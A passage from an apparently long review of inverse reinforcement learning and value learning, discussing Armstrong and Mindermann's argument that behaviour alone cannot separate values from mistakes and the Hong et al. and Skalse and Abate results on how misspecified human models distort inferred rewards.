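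How far ahead people look is another source of error, and it may vary from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, test this on records of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their algorithm learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. Another network estimates each policy's weight in the current situation. The method assumes that people's values stay the same while their foresight changes.

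On new episodes, the algorithm's top guess matched the person's action 64.7% of the time for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard algorithm with unlimited foresight. Letting foresight vary within an episode worked better than fixing it, which gave 61.7% and 67.5%. Plain imitation, which infers no rewards, was more accurate than all of these, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

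The more realistic planner had much less effect on the inferred values. The rewards from Kim and colleagues' algorithm correlated with those from the standard one at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Separate training runs of the same algorithm agreed only about as closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.88. The better predictions therefore came mainly from a better account of how people plan. Which rewards were closer to the truth is unknown, because the study had no independent measure of what the participants valued.

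## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Each method in the previous section needed something besides behaviour, such as a list of possible biases or examples with known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is unavoidable. Even a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from that alone what the person values and where they go wrong.

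### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy, p(R). The learner has access only to the policy and has to infer both p and R from it. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

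Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. This planner works for every reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule any of them out.

Suppose a friend sometimes offers a person a cigarette and sometimes lunch, and the person always accepts. Declining is worth 0. Here are five explanations.

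| Explanation | Value of accepting a cigarette | Value of accepting lunch | Planner | What a learner maximising this reward would provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | −1 | 1 | Takes the better option, but always gives in to cigarettes | Lunch only |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Accepts everything, whatever it is worth | No reason to provide either |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 1 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Both |
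| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | −1 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Neither |
| Reverse of "wants to quit" | 1 | −1 | Takes the worse option, but always accepts cigarettes | Cigarettes only |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but they imply every possible way of treating the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. Anyone can construct these three for any policy without knowing anything about the person. In the indifferent explanation, the planner contains all of the behaviour and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the greedy explanation, the reward function contains all of the behaviour, giving 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy explanation reverses the signs, so the person makes a mistake every time.

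Observing the person in more environments can reduce some kinds of ambiguity about rewards, but not the ambiguity between values and mistakes. If a doctor offered the smoker a cure, the smoker's response would be one more part of the policy, and all three degenerate explanations would fit it too. Assuming that people plan the same way in every environment doesn't help either, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, someone who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative.

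In terms of Bayes' rule, the learner needs the probability of the behaviour under each reward function:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over every planner p

This cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that a description of how things are cannot, on its own, establish how they ought to be.

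### What a wrong explanation could cost

The regret of a learner's policy is the reward it could have earned under the person's true reward function, minus what it does earn. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about regret that Tom Everitt and co-workers proved in 2017. If the true reward function could be any function with values between −1 and 1, then for every policy π

largest possible regret of π ≥ ½ × largest possible regret of any policy

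Suppose a learner has to choose between two options for a person. The worst possible regret is 2, which happens when it picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. A learner that always picks the same option risks the full 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, a learner that picks one and maximises it can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

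The theorem concerns the worst case, and it applies equally to a learner that does nothing. It also covers reward functions that nobody would take seriously, such as one for a person who wants to starve. It shows that a learner with no assumptions has no guarantee of doing well, but not how badly such a learner would usually do.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face data that many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work for inferring values. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

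A program for a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction, to apply one to the other, to produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A few extra instructions also turn the policy's program into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner, for instance, needs only an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy.

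Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe and each extra step adds at most 100. Then no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the three degenerate pairs need at most about 1,000,300, so they are within about 400 bits of the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes few bits, so the programs for the smoker who wants to quit and the smoker who hates lunch are similar in length.

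Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include such differences. In the degenerate explanations, the size of the person's mistakes is the same everywhere, so it takes almost no space to describe.

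Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated planners, or only complicated reward functions, fails because every degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could then use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

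#### How much of this is proved

The theorem that every reward function fits the behaviour and the construction of the degenerate pairs need no special assumptions, but the results about program length do, because length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one that can express the extra steps in a small number of bits, but they leave how small to intuition. Most ordinary languages would probably qualify, since a greedy planner is a short loop.

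However, a small difference in the length of two explanations can make a large difference in their probability. In the usual version of a preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If reversing the signs takes ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less likely than the original. A preference for simplicity might then favour the explanation that the smoker wants to quit over the explanation that the smoker hates lunch, though nobody has shown which is shorter.

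The weakest step is the claim that reasonable explanations are longer than degenerate ones. It is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. The details about biases show that a reasonable explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If people act by pursuing goals with limited skill, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and the imperfect planner that pursues them. The degenerate explanations, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

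This would work only if there were a simple way to calculate people's biases from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. This is some evidence for the conjecture, though other simple rules also took thousands of years to find. NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's response convincing. The same reviewer thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt's and that the argument about simplicity was the important part.

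A learner that acts on someone's behalf uses the reward function itself, so it matters which of the explanations it adopts. Rival theories with identical predictions may exist in every science, but in physics they do little harm because people mostly want the predictions.

### Unlimited data without a model of mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because real learners have far less to work with, and considers even this version far from solved.

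A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate them. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their mistakes. Accuracy cannot guide the search for such a model, because the accuracy is the same however the behaviour is divided into good decisions and mistakes. Christiano also doubts that human imperfections would be any easier to describe than the whole of human behaviour. A principled answer to the question of what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a learner to infer.

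Christiano's argument doesn't depend on programming languages or on a definition of simplicity. It is also less conclusive, since it shows only that nobody knows how to model mistakes well, not that doing so is impossible. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains. They might be enough for driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

There is good evidence for the claim about narrow domains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers inferred people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It is reasonable to assume that most people choose decent routes most of the time.

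Economists make the same assumption about larger decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied little, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. The researchers inferred people's preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and concluded that lowering this tax and raising the one on fuel would make most citizens better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, sales figures could test the predictions about car sales. But the conclusion that people would be better off also assumes that their purchases reflect what they want, which sales figures could not confirm.

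### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal. A learner might mistakenly conclude that the person enjoys the work. Better data could expose this error, because the learner would wrongly predict that the person would carry on working even if a shortcut to the goal appeared. But the data companies collect may leave out the events that would expose it. Records of someone's internet use, for example, might show months of reading course notes but not the exam or internship the reading was for.

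Steinhardt and Evans's example of a smoker called Bob is harder. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment for smoking that always worked existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. A learner that infers that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans think the learner could still be wrong about what he values, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

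Someone could reply that Bob does value smoking, and only believes or says that he doesn't. The dispute is then about which of his attitudes count as his values, and observing more of his smoking would not settle it. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point that separating values from mistakes requires a normative judgement. It also suggests that in some cases there may be no single correct answer for a learner to find.

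Assumptions can enter even before the learner considers rewards. Suppose a video shows a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. The learner has to decide whether the blow expresses the pilot's values. If it uses a ready-made action-recognition system, it adopts that system's classification without examining it.

In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, the learner that predicted people's actions most accurately was almost completely wrong about their rewards. This is still the best evidence that a learner can predict behaviour well without learning the values behind it.

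### Borrowing the assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, nobody seriously considers that a person eating lunch might hate food and be trying to make themselves miserable. If a designer could write down a small set of such assumptions, a learner might be able to infer the rest from data.

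Ruling out absurd explanations of behaviour is much easier than choosing between plausible ones. The modest assumption that people generally pursue their goals more than they work against them rules out the anti-greedy planner. But it does not favour the explanation that a smoker wants to quit. If anything, it favours the greedy explanation, in which the smoker likes cigarettes and never errs.

People also disagree about plausible explanations of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A designer who relies on human judgement therefore has to assume that people's shared judgements are correct, and decide whose to use where they differ.

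*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which is the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A learner with this assumption would expect mistakes that save effort, and would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

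The assumption that people's mistakes come from making sensible use of limited resources excludes anti-greedy planners, because someone who consistently works against their own goals is not making sensible use of anything. It also gives a reason to expect some mistakes rather than others, which a list of known biases does not. But it is a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not prove that it is strong enough to identify a person's values. It seems to explain a forgotten password better than addiction, where people may keep making the same choice after years of thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that some biases may have been a sensible use of limited resources only in the environments where humans evolved, and that a learner that explains them this way would have to assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

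### Asking the person

A learner that asks a smoker whether they want to quit is still relying on behaviour, because speech is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy can include everything a person would ever say. For any set of values, some planner would lead a person with those values to say "I want to quit". To use the answer as evidence, the learner has to assume that the person is sincere, understands the question and knows their own values.

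These assumptions are easier to defend than a complete model of someone's mistakes, and speech can express things that choices can't. A person who smokes because they enjoy it and one who smokes despite wanting to stop may make identical choices but describe them differently. Asking is therefore the most useful of the replies for cases like Bob's, though it is far from reliable. According to studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and people often fail to notice their own biases. If the answer depends on how somebody asks, the learner also needs an assumption about which way of asking is best.

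Language might also help a learner understand what people value in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that decisions alone may reveal too little about concepts such as helpfulness or honesty, and that language models seem to learn a good deal about these concepts from text. This approach assumes that the way people use such words is a good guide to what they care about.

### Known rewards and looking inside

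Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and propose learning from tasks with known rewards as a practical way around it. This method assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use, and that the reward labels, which someone has to provide, are correct. Schwarzer and colleagues took the rewards from a simulator in their experiments, and they leave estimating rewards from sources such as people's preferences or facial expressions as an open problem. Labels based on what people say bring back the assumptions about sincerity and self-knowledge. If an experimenter assigns the goal, the learner has to assume that participants adopted it and weren't, for example, just trying to finish quickly and collect their payment.

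Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. She might want to win money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

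Alice's choice is the same in both cases, but the steps leading to it differ. If she were a computer program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above 50%, a reader of the code would conclude that she wanted money. This assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A human brain has no such labels, so researchers would need a theory of which brain activity represents a belief and which represents a desire.

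### Whether a reward function is the right target

Some critics think it is a mistake to search for a person's true reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any two outcomes can be compared under a single reward function, whereas people sometimes can't compare them. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good.

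Standard reward functions also have trouble representing values that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each state includes the relevant history. Utility functions avoid this problem because they can assign a value to a whole sequence of events, but they make the ambiguity worse. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more than oranges, or, as in the greedy explanation, they may have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

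*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends this criticism to assistance games, in which the learner is uncertain which reward function the person has but assumes that one exists. If some values cannot be measured on a common scale, the learner could keep revising its estimate forever without considering that there is no such function to estimate.

Preferences may also change through contact with the system learning them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, and that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences may succeed by shaping them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with manipulative advertising. Someone who buys the product may want it, or the advert may have overridden their judgement, and the purchase fits both explanations. Worse, a system that maximises an inferred reward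 function may have a reason to override choices it classifies as irrational.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several standards, combine these evaluations as far as they can, and then decide. This is probably more realistic than a planner with a single reward function, but it gives the learner three hidden parts to infer instead of two. The learner is even less likely to identify them from behaviour alone, so it needs assumptions even more.

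Their more radical suggestion is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as what a good assistant would do, instead of targeting preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards, so nobody would have to infer them from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would not apply. The approach assumes that people can reach an agreement and that a system can tell what the agreed standards require. It would still need a human model, since a good assistant has to work out whether a user who asks for cigarettes would rather have help to quit.

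## Whether small errors in the model cause small errors in the values

No model of a human is exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right values. If it does, each improvement in psychology should make value learning more accurate. Otherwise, an error too small for anyone to notice could leave the learner with badly wrong values. Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically, and one is much more optimistic than the other.

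### A tiny change that ruins the inference

The optimists are Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, although *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* starts with bad news. They describe a reward function by one or more unknown numbers, its parameters θ. Instead of keeping a probability for every θ, their learner picks the one under which its human model makes the observed behaviour most probable. Its error is the squared distance between this θ and the true one. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence:

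KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)), where the sum runs over every action a

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the human model assigns to that action. The KL divergence is 0 if P(a) and Q(a) are equal for every action.

With continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in θ. For any human model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a planner that is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function. If the person has this planner, the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

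In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). High numbers give the most reward when θ is near 1, and low numbers when it is near 0. The learner assumes noisy rationality, sees a single choice very close to 1, and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is about 0, but the person is about a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny interval around that number than noisy rationality implies. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they choose from it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between their behavior and the assumed model is about 0.01. The learner's estimate is still wrong by almost the whole range of θ.

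Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk must affect exactly the action that the learner sees, and a person with that quirk would rarely take that action. Still, the result rules out any guarantee that depends only on the human model being close to the truth.

### When the error stays in proportion

The good news requires two conditions. One is that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best under the correct human model. The other, strong log-concavity, concerns how the logarithm of each action's probability changes with θ. Plotted against θ, it must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ² for some positive number c. Then

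expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the states the person visits and only their true reward function. The human model can therefore be wrong about states the person never visits, or about people with other values, without loosening the bound.

With plenty of data, the learner's human model at the true θ gives the person's choices a lower average log-probability than the correct model does, and the difference is the KL divergence. No θ can make the learner's model fit better than the correct model, so the learner's chosen θ fits better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence. Log-concavity makes the fit fall by at least (c/2)d² at a distance d from the chosen θ. If d is the distance to the true θ, d² is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

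The earlier choice between a waypoint worth 1 now and a goal worth θ three steps later satisfies both conditions. Suppose θ and β are both 2, and the person's discount factor is 0.94 but the learner assumes 0.95. The learner matches the person's choices when 0.95³ × θ equals 0.94³ × 2, so it infers that θ is 1.94. The squared error is 0.004. If the learner considers values of θ from 0 to 3, c is about 0.12, the KL divergence is about 0.0009, and the bound is about 0.016. A larger mismatch causes a larger error. If the person's discount factor were 0.5, the learner would infer that θ is 0.29.

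The bound can be very loose. If the learner considered values of θ up to 10, c would be less than a millionth and the bound would exceed 2,000, although the actual error would still be 0.004. Someone who valued the goal at 10 would almost always choose it, so their choices would reveal very little about its exact value. The bound allows for such a person even when the actual person values the goal less.

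Log-concavity roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again as θ rises further. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further should not make them prefer vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a 3-by-3 grid, where going up leads to the larger of two rewards, θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, θ could therefore be in either range, and a small error in the learner's human model could move its estimate from one range to the other.

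Hong and colleagues also calculate how two systematic errors affect the KL divergence. One is short-sightedness, where the person's discount factor is γ\* but the learner assumes γ. The other is a false belief about the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each new state. A is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward.

| Error | Average KL divergence is at most |
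|---|---|
| Wrong discount factor | 2AR × \|γ − γ\*\| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*)) |
| False belief about the dynamics | 2AR × Δ / (1 − γ)² |

Here Δ is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes. Both limits grow in proportion to the error, which is encouraging, but their actual values are of little use. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the first limit is 500. Multiplying it by 2/c to bound the error in θ could easily give a figure larger than any possible error.

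### Tests on grids and a spacecraft

Because the formulas are loose, the experiments matter more. Hong and colleagues used three 8-by-4 grids containing walls, lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, for which it considered 64 values between 1 and 4. It assumed the person was noisily rational, but the simulated people either underestimated how often moves went wrong or discounted the future too steeply.

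In all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the KL divergence was small. As the false belief grew, both the error and the KL divergence grew much faster in one grid than in the others. The error therefore seems to depend more on how much a bias changes behaviour than on how large the bias is.

They repeated the test in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used, and found the same pattern. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

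The last test used recordings of ten of the researchers' colleagues at Berkeley. These pilots often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single model to imitate all ten and treated it as the real person. They then gave the learner a series of human models, starting with a nearly optimal pilot and mixing in more and more of the imitation model. As the human model improved, the error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps.

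This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and its human model improved by moving straight towards the correct model. A designer who adds a bias from the psychology literature to a human model can't be sure of the same steady improvement, because the new model might be better in some respects and worse in others. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

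### Which errors preserve the right choices

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a guarantee that holds whatever the person values. They write f for the learner's human model and g for the person's planner, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is R\*, a learner with unlimited data settles on some reward function R that satisfies

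f(R) = g(R\*)

The human model is robust to the planner if, for every possible R\*, every R that solves this equation is equivalent to R\*. Further conditions exclude special cases, such as behaviour that is impossible under the human model.

Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies, or only if they rank all policies in the same order. The second standard is stricter, and it matters because real systems rarely find the best policy, so they have to choose among inferior ones.

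| Human model | Best policies stay the same | Ranking of all policies stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | If the person's likeliest actions are always the optimal ones | Only if β is the only thing wrong |
| Causal entropy maximisation | In some cases that are hard to describe simply | Only if the weight on unpredictability is the only thing wrong |
| Perfect optimality | Never | Never |

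A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, so it preserves their ranking. If the person's β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, the learner infers rewards half as large as the true ones, in the same order. Overestimating β led the learner to the wrong answer in the earlier example because it could choose only between a preference of 1 point and indifference, so the correctly rescaled preference was not an option.

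For the weaker standard, suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and a person takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. This person is not noisily rational, since they make the large mistake as often as the small one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers that the first option is better than each of the others by ln 8, or about 2.1, and that the other two are equally good. It identifies the best option correctly, but if that option became unavailable, it would have no basis for choosing between the other two.

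This is good support for noisy rationality because it covers almost any pattern of slips, though not someone who usually makes the worse choice, such as the smoker who wants to quit.

The assumption of perfect optimality has no such tolerance. Under noisy rationality, the learner also sees exact probabilities, many of which have no bearing on which action is best, so a person can depart from them harmlessly. An optimal person's behaviour reveals only which actions are best, so it contains no irrelevant detail in which a person could differ.

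### Changes to the reward that nobody could see

Potential shaping, a kind of change to the reward function, explains why none of the three human models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

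Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from the same starting point by the same amount, so it doesn't change any decision. Even a learner that watches the person forever cannot tell whether the person's reward function includes the shaping.

The cancellation works only for one discount factor. Suppose the shaping uses γ₁ and somebody evaluates it with γ₂. It splits into two parts:

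γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in the first brackets does not affect decisions at γ₂. The second part is a bonus or penalty for reaching s′, which does affect them. This part can be arbitrarily large even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal, because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

The waypoint example shows how strange the hidden rewards can be. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 has learned that going for the goal is worth about 1.71, but it has no information about when the rewards arrive. All three rows below fit that value.

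| Reward after two steps | Reward after three steps | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| 950 | −998 | 1.71 | 10.50 |
| −950 | 1,002 | 1.71 | −7.17 |

At 0.95, the three reward functions lead to identical behaviour. At 0.94, the goal is far better than the waypoint under the second reward function and far worse under the third.

A wrong belief about the dynamics causes a similar problem. Suppose turning left is believed to lead to a clear road or a traffic jam with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward for the clear road and subtracting 100 from the reward for the jam leaves the expected reward of turning left unchanged, so the person's behaviour stays the same. But if the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the change adds 2 to the expected reward, and larger numbers could add any amount. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution,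 after the symbol for the next state. Forbidding rewards that depend on the outcome of an action does not solve the problem. A designer can still build potential shaping from expected outcomes, and that also stops cancelling when the probabilities are wrong.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

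### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In 2023, Skalse and Abate could classify an inferred reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not. They supposed that if the discount factor was nearly right, the inferred reward function would lead to roughly the right decisions, but a year later they found that this isn't guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, need a way to measure partial errors. They reject the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because it can be large when decisions stay the same and small when they reverse. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a reward function that is far from the original but changes no decision, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite actions.

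They use a distance called STARC instead. It treats each reward function as a list of numbers and has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from it only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, pick the smallest one.
2. Rescale the result to have length 1.
3. Take half of the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any other. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal (unrelated) reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71.

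Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, nothing can guarantee that the learned reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true if the learner is wrong about the dynamics. The table above shows why. If the hidden rewards in its last two rows are large enough, those two reward functions become almost exact opposites at a discount factor of 0.94, yet both fit the behaviour at 0.95. Unless the person is indifferent between all policies, at least one of the two is therefore about 0.71 or more from the true reward function, and a learner that settles on it could have learned nothing useful. This matters because the right discount factor is hard to find. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future differ a good deal.

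They also prove a more general result for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including noisy rationality. An arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function into nearly the opposite of the true one. The result applies to errors from limited data as well as errors in the human model.

The simplest case is a person who barely cares. With β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This is the largest possible error under STARC, which ignores how strong preferences are, but almost no error under squared distance. If the person is nearly indifferent, squared distance seems closer to the truth, since B is almost as good for them as A. But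 behaviour reveals only the product of β and the strength of the preference. If the person cares a great deal and chooses very unreliably, the same shift could correspond to a serious mistake about their values.

The 2024 paper also describes exactly when someone can depart from noisy rationality and a model that assumes it will still infer nearly the right values. Whatever the person values, they must behave just like a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function. Someone who consistently overvalues sweets by 2% would probably meet this condition. A short-sighted person generally does not, because their errors depend on when rewards arrive.

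### Why the two answers differ

The theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the designer knows the form of the reward function and has to fill in some numbers, and that only one set of numbers fits best. In their grids, the reward for ordinary squares was fixed at zero, which ruled out a reward of 950 followed by a penalty of 998. Hong and colleagues also average over the data that the person is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and count a human model as a failure if it goes wrong for even one of them.

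Each side can fairly criticise the other. Skalse and Abate reject the assumption of a unique best reward function and call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". Hong and colleagues could reply that the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's proofs involve reward functions that no sensible learner would choose. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours modest rewards would give very little weight to the last two rows of the table.

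Skalse and Abate accept part of this. They note that if the reward function rewards only a single transition, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong one does no harm by that standard. More generally, suppose a designer can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the learner always picks from that set when it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the inferred reward function will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. It is hard to find a set small enough to exclude the bad cases but large enough to include what the person wants. Some people care about how they reach a goal as well as whether they reach it, so a designer who rules out rewards for the steps before the goal will sometimes be wrong.

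The optimistic answer therefore suits narrow tasks, such as finding where a pilot wants to land or how a commuter trades time against tolls. In these tasks, the designer can list the things that might matter and check whether the choices change smoothly as the unknown numbers change. The pessimistic answer suits a learner with a very flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, meant to capture someone's values in general. The data can't rule out hidden rewards, so only the learner's prior or training method can keep it from adding them.

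Chan and colleagues' simulations are consistent with both views, since wrong human models caused large errors and less wrong ones often caused smaller ones.

### Moving to a new environment

Both groups agree that new environments are a problem. Hong and colleagues chose to measure the distance between parameters partly because they could not bound how well a system would perform in a new environment. In some environments, a small difference between two reward functions leads to a large difference in results.

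Even a perfect human model does not guarantee that the learned values will be right in a new environment, because hidden reward terms that cancelled out in the original environment may not cancel out in the new one. Skalse and Abate prove that this applies to any change in the dynamics or the discount factor. Their positive results carry over only to a new starting point in the same environment.

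#### Correcting someone's impatience

A designer may want to change the discount factor on purpose. Someone who discounts hyperbolically keeps reversing their plans, and an assistant might try to pursue their values as a consistent person would. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to do so.

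In one example, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, which is worth 0, looks better.

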